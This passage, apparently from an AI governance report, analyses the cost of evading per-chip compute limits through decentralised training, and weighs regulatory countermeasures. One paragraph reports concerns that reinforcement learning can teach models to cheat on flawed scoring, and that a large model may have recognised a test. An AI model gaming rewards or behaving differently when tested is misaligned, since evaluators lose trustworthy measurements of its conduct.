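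| 10²⁶ | SB 53 threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 180 |

The cost is hardly a deterrent at the bottom of this range. An operator could break a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations for $1.6 million, using two pods. That is about 30% more than an ordinary cluster would cost.

For the largest run, the operator pays $3.8 billion, about 180 times the $21 million cost of an ordinary cluster of about 410 H100s that could train an equally good model. Lost learning and the wrong model size multiply the cost by 12. Most of the remaining increase comes from idle chips, because the two largest runs split each copy of the model between two pods. In the 10²⁶ run, each chip does only about 7% as much useful work as in the smallest run.

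The $3.8 billion run costs more than 120 times as much as the $31 million run but provides only three times the effective compute. The simulator probably exaggerates this rise in cost, because it minimizes the cost of performing a given number of operations rather than the cost of getting a good model. An operator aiming for a good model would arrange the run differently and might pay much less.

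The high costs also depend on the pods being very small. Rahman notes that costs grow much more slowly if the operator can use larger pods. For fixed sets of 256 chips, which are 16 times as large as the pods in the table, the estimated cost multiple for a run of 10²⁶ operations was only about 3.

### Do combined limits multiply the cost?

A regulator could impose several limits at once, such as halving each chip's speed and confining chips to pods of 256. For the 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations, the speed cap alone would raise the number of chips from 29,000 to 58,000. The pod limit alone would raise it to about 91,000, by Epoch AI's estimate of the learning penalty from splitting a run across pods. Together they would raise it to about 216,000, or 7.4 times the original number. This is more than the product of the separate increases (2 × 3.1 = 6.2) because slower chips mean more pods, and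 a run with more pods learns less efficiently.

Other limits can be met with a single workaround. Suppose the regulator combines the same speed cap with a cumulative cap that limits each chip to a quarter of the work it would normally do in 100 days. The cumulative cap alone forces the operator to use 116,000 chips. Even at half speed, that many chips finish in 50 days, so the speed cap adds no cost and the combined multiple is 4 instead of 8.

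One limit can weaken another. A pod of slower chips takes longer over each training step, so it has more time to send its updates. Halving the chips' speed therefore halves the bandwidth a pod of the same size needs, which makes a bandwidth limit easier to meet. Low-communication training, the usual response to a bandwidth limit, may also make the synchronized swings in power use that reveal training harder to detect.

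The most promising combinations of limits are those where adapting to one makes the other harder to meet. A memory limit pushes the operator to split a large model between pods, but splitting needs far more traffic than a slow link can carry. The two most expensive runs in Rahman's table face this conflict. But an operator who starts from a strong open model can skip most of the pretraining and so avoid most of the cost that either limit adds.

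### How close the result would be to the frontier

The $3.8 billion run is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations. Reported sizes of frontier training runs differ by a factor of ten or more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

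The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less than 10²⁶. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5. If he is right, the evader's model would have between a fiftieth and a fourteenth of a leading model's compute. If the leading model used 10²⁶, it would have about a fifth.

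A smaller run could still be harmful. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and developers now get much more from each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to 机器之心. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

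An evader with enough hardware would also need efficient training methods to match Anthropic. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and it keeps most of its methods secret. An operator limited to published methods would get a weaker model from the same compute. backslashN therefore worries about Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. Plan A assumes that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances, but monitoring gets harder as the clusters needed get smaller.

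### Who would pay

A workaround is worth trying if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

(1 − p) × V > C + p × F

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its operator, the workaround adds $3.8 billion in costs, and the operator has a 50% chance of getting caught before the model is useful. With no penalty, the operator expects to gain $1.2 billion. A fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, would barely change that. A penalty of $5 billion would turn the gain into an expected loss of $1.3 billion.

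#### A small group

Small groups could afford the cheaper runs in Rahman's table. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture funding for the main decentralised training startups by mid-2025. That would cover the hardware for the $91 million run, but not for the $441 million run.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will reach frontier scale this decade. Templar, the largest active network it found at the end of 2025, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and a frontier data centre could perform about 300 times as many. But Epoch AI estimated, based on Bitcoin and the volunteer project Folding@home, that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of infrastructure, and the same amount would pay for a gigawatt data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

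This forecast offers reassurance that small groups are unlikely to reach the frontier, but it provides little support for per-chip limits. Small groups fall short because they cannot gather enough chips, which would be true without any limit. Epoch AI also expects small groups' models not to trail very far behind, because training methods and chips keep improving. A rule meant to prevent models with a particular dangerous ability could therefore fail long before a small group reaches the frontier.

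#### A large company

The $3.8 billion of hardware would be a modest expense for the largest companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, or up to about $3.9 billion a week. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so $3.8 billion would cover about five weeks of it.

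A lead over competitors can be worth much more than a training run costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The company overtook OpenAI during that period. Better models cannot explain all of that growth, but even a small part of it would cover the cost of Rahman's most expensive run.

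Companies have little reason to evade today's laws. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from large developers, and complying costs far less than a workaround. Rahman accepts that the extra costs are currently "economically unpalatable" but warns that developers may be willing to pay them if regulation becomes a bottleneck.

Under a ban, the company could no longer get the same model lawfully, so evasion would become more tempting. But it would also have trouble selling a model trained in secret, because customers and rivals would ask how it had been trained. Such a model would be worth most to a company that could use it internally, for example to speed up its own research. A penalty that cut off the company's chip supply could cost it far more than the workaround.

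#### A state

A large state can pay for the hardware and use the model in secret, for intelligence or military work. Foreign regulators can't fine it, and its staff have few safe ways to report the training to them. The main penalties are sanctions and the reactions of rival states.

A state may already own enough chips for frontier training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the US. Epoch AI put the world total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A tenth of that is about 20 times the 75,000 H100s in Rahman's run of 10²⁶ operations. Cost alone would not deter a state with that much hardware if it saw the model as a matter of national security. A poorer state with few chips would face roughly the same difficulty as a company without its own fleet of chips.

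### The evidence a workaround leaves

If the cost does not deter an operator, the regulator can still try to keep it from getting the chips. Rahman's 75,000 chips are about 0.5% of the late-2025 world total. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After another year at that rate, the same chips would be about 0.15% of the total. A registry would have to account for almost every chip to rule out a run of this size.

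Smuggling makes deterrence harder. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The chips in Rahman's most expensive run would cost about $1.9 billion, excluding servers and networking. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, but smugglers seem to have moved roughly enough for a run of that size.

A scattered operation also leaves evidence when people buy the chips, rent the buildings, and install and maintain the equipment. If every pod stood at its own site, and each site had a 0.1% chance of exposure per year, an operation with 34 pods would have about a 7% chance of exposure over two years. With 4,706 pods, exposure would be almost certain. The 0.1% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that sites are independent, which they would not be, but the example shows why Rahman prefers measures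 that force evaders to use more pods.

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against states and other operators, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
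| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps on internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments, not measurements, and none is higher than medium against a state.

To check where a registered chip is, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning too. But manufacturers can't add these checks to many of the chips already in use.

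Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalty. Inspections also have a precedent in the 18 a year that the US and Russia each carried out at the other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. Finding a single pod could expose the rest of the operation, but training can continue after the loss of some pods, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

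Traffic monitoring scores badly because most internet traffic is encrypted and the pods need so little bandwidth. Rahman's run of 10²⁵ operations uses less than 40 Mbit/s per pod, which is below the average upload speed of a US household.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the news site Transformer that fears about decentralised training are overstated (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier training run, so governments could track their purchases even if the chips were spread over many sites. Anyone training in secret would also need large construction projects to connect their sites by optical fibre.

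The point about ownership is strong and applies to every kind of lawful company. The point about fibre applies to large sites that synchronise constantly, but not to Rahman's pods, which use household-speed connections. Transformer itself warns that reinforcement learning may remove the need for fibre links.

Much of this evidence also disappears if the operator does not need to scatter its pods. Rahman's evader scatters them because a treaty requires the registration of larger clusters. A per-chip limit alone has no such requirement, so an operator whose chips all obey the limit could put thousands of pods in one ordinary data centre, with one maintenance team and one electricity contract. An inspector would need a separate rule to ask what the pods were doing together.

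### Searching cloud records for split runs

An operator who rents chips leaves a different trail, in the cloud providers' records. Seferis and Fist designed a method to search those records for compute structuring. It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's operations, bandwidth and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
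- Providers verify their customers' identities.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central authority.
- Customers want a new model within about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of the necessary records but share few of them. International reporting would need cooperation between the US, the EU and China, which Seferis and Fist consider the main difficulty.

The method first sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training" by comparing each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and one above only one or two as potentially training. The operations threshold has to be well below the legal limit because small jobs can add up to a large one. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a legal limit of 10²⁶.

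Next, the method adds up all of one customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, which could be stages of a single run. It also combines jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, as well as mixtures of the two kinds. If the total exceeds the legal limit, an inspector investigates.

A high combined speed also triggers an inspection. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold to match their three-year standard, which for a run of 10²⁶ operations is about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation.

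The method should work well against a run split into successive jobs, because passing partly trained weights from one job to the next does not reduce the total work. But the method depends on reliable identity checks, since two accounts under unrelated names would count as two customers. Billing addresses, payment cards, network addresses and device identifiers could help link them.

Seferis and Fist think disguises are a weaker defence than they seem, because an operator can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They make the same argument about bandwidth, but it is less convincing there. They expected communication to remain detectable at frontier scale even after a 1,000-fold cut, but the methods used for *Covenant-72B* cut it more than 4,000-fold. The threshold for data exchanged between jobs would therefore have to be lower than they probably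 had in mind, and more innocent customers would exceed it.

Seferis and Fist admit that the method fails in one case, when jobs train almost independently, such as separate experts that the operator merges at the end. So far, researchers have mainly used separate training to add skills to an existing model, which limits the problem for frontier pretraining. The method also works better if each piece of the run has to be large, because ten large jobs are easier to find than a hundred small ones.

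Kryś and colleagues say that finding parallel jobs will be difficult unless providers share information, and they found in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was too slow. Providers also cannot detect jobs run by an operator who owns the chips.

Deterrence depends heavily on information that a chip cannot collect by itself, such as registries, whistleblower reports, inspections and cloud records. Supporters of per-chip limits had hoped to make such information unnecessary. Al Ramiah and colleagues build this dependence into their proposal, comparing chip limits, tracing and law to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if any one is missing.

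### How long the cost would last

Critics of compute thresholds expect them to fail as AI training becomes more efficient. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as compute gets cheaper, but that if regulators raise it to spare them, developers learn to build equally capable models below it. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

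The critic also argues that evaders can use a threshold for identity checks in data centres to work out exactly how small to make each piece of a run. This worry applies to per-chip limits too, since operators must know a limit to follow it. Hyperdimensional expects distributed training to improve because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit, but concedes that nobody knows how far it will improve.

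Compression has improved quickly. Rahman originally assumed that operators could compress their updates 16-fold, which is an important input to his simulator. He raised the assumption to 150-fold after a single experiment, *Covenant-72B*, achieved 146-fold compression.

In Rahman's table, cost rises steeply with compute, so the deterrent is especially sensitive to software progress. If software keeps improving about threefold a year, as it has recently, a model that takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ effective operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁴ in a year. In the table, that much effective compute costs between $31 million and $91 million, compared with $3.8 billion for the original amount. At the slower rate Rahman expects under an international agreement, 50% a year, the same reduction would take about 2.7 years. However, an evader would have to learn the new methods, and frontier models would have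 advanced by then.

Progress may also have accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, finds from OpenAI's published figures that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs and better methods could both contribute, so the figure does not directly measure how much cheaper training has become. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in a broader index of the models' abilities.

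Regulators can lower the thresholds as models come to need less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular expert reviews, with broad capability tests to show when this has happened. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, warns that 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家. Sacks objects that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones.

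For a per-chip limit, another drawback of a lower threshold is that the additional models it forbids are the cheapest for an evader to train. A run just above 10²⁶ operations in small pods costs $3.8 billion, while one just above 10²⁵ costs $31 million.

A chip limit that mainly raised the cost of pretraining could also push developers towards riskier methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan raises a similar concern about a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan argues that developers would turn to smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which any flaw in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest. Kaplan calls this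 evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model may have been better at recognising a test.

Others value limits because they delay forbidden training. Seferis and Fist aim to delay a forbidden run by years, not to make it impossible. In the LessWrong discussion about Plan A, a commenter called 2001zhaozhao argued that cheaper covert projects shorten the pause an agreement can achieve. On this view, a limit that deters most operators for two or three years is useful if governments use that time.

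The delay in introducing the chips would remove much of that advantage. Petrie and Aarne estimated that it would take at least 3.7 years before chips with built-in controls could replace old ones. If training software became three times as efficient each year until then, a model that takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about 3.6 × 10²³, less than *Covenant-72B* used. If efficiency improved by 50% a year instead, the model would need about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost between $6 million and $31 million according to Rahman's table.
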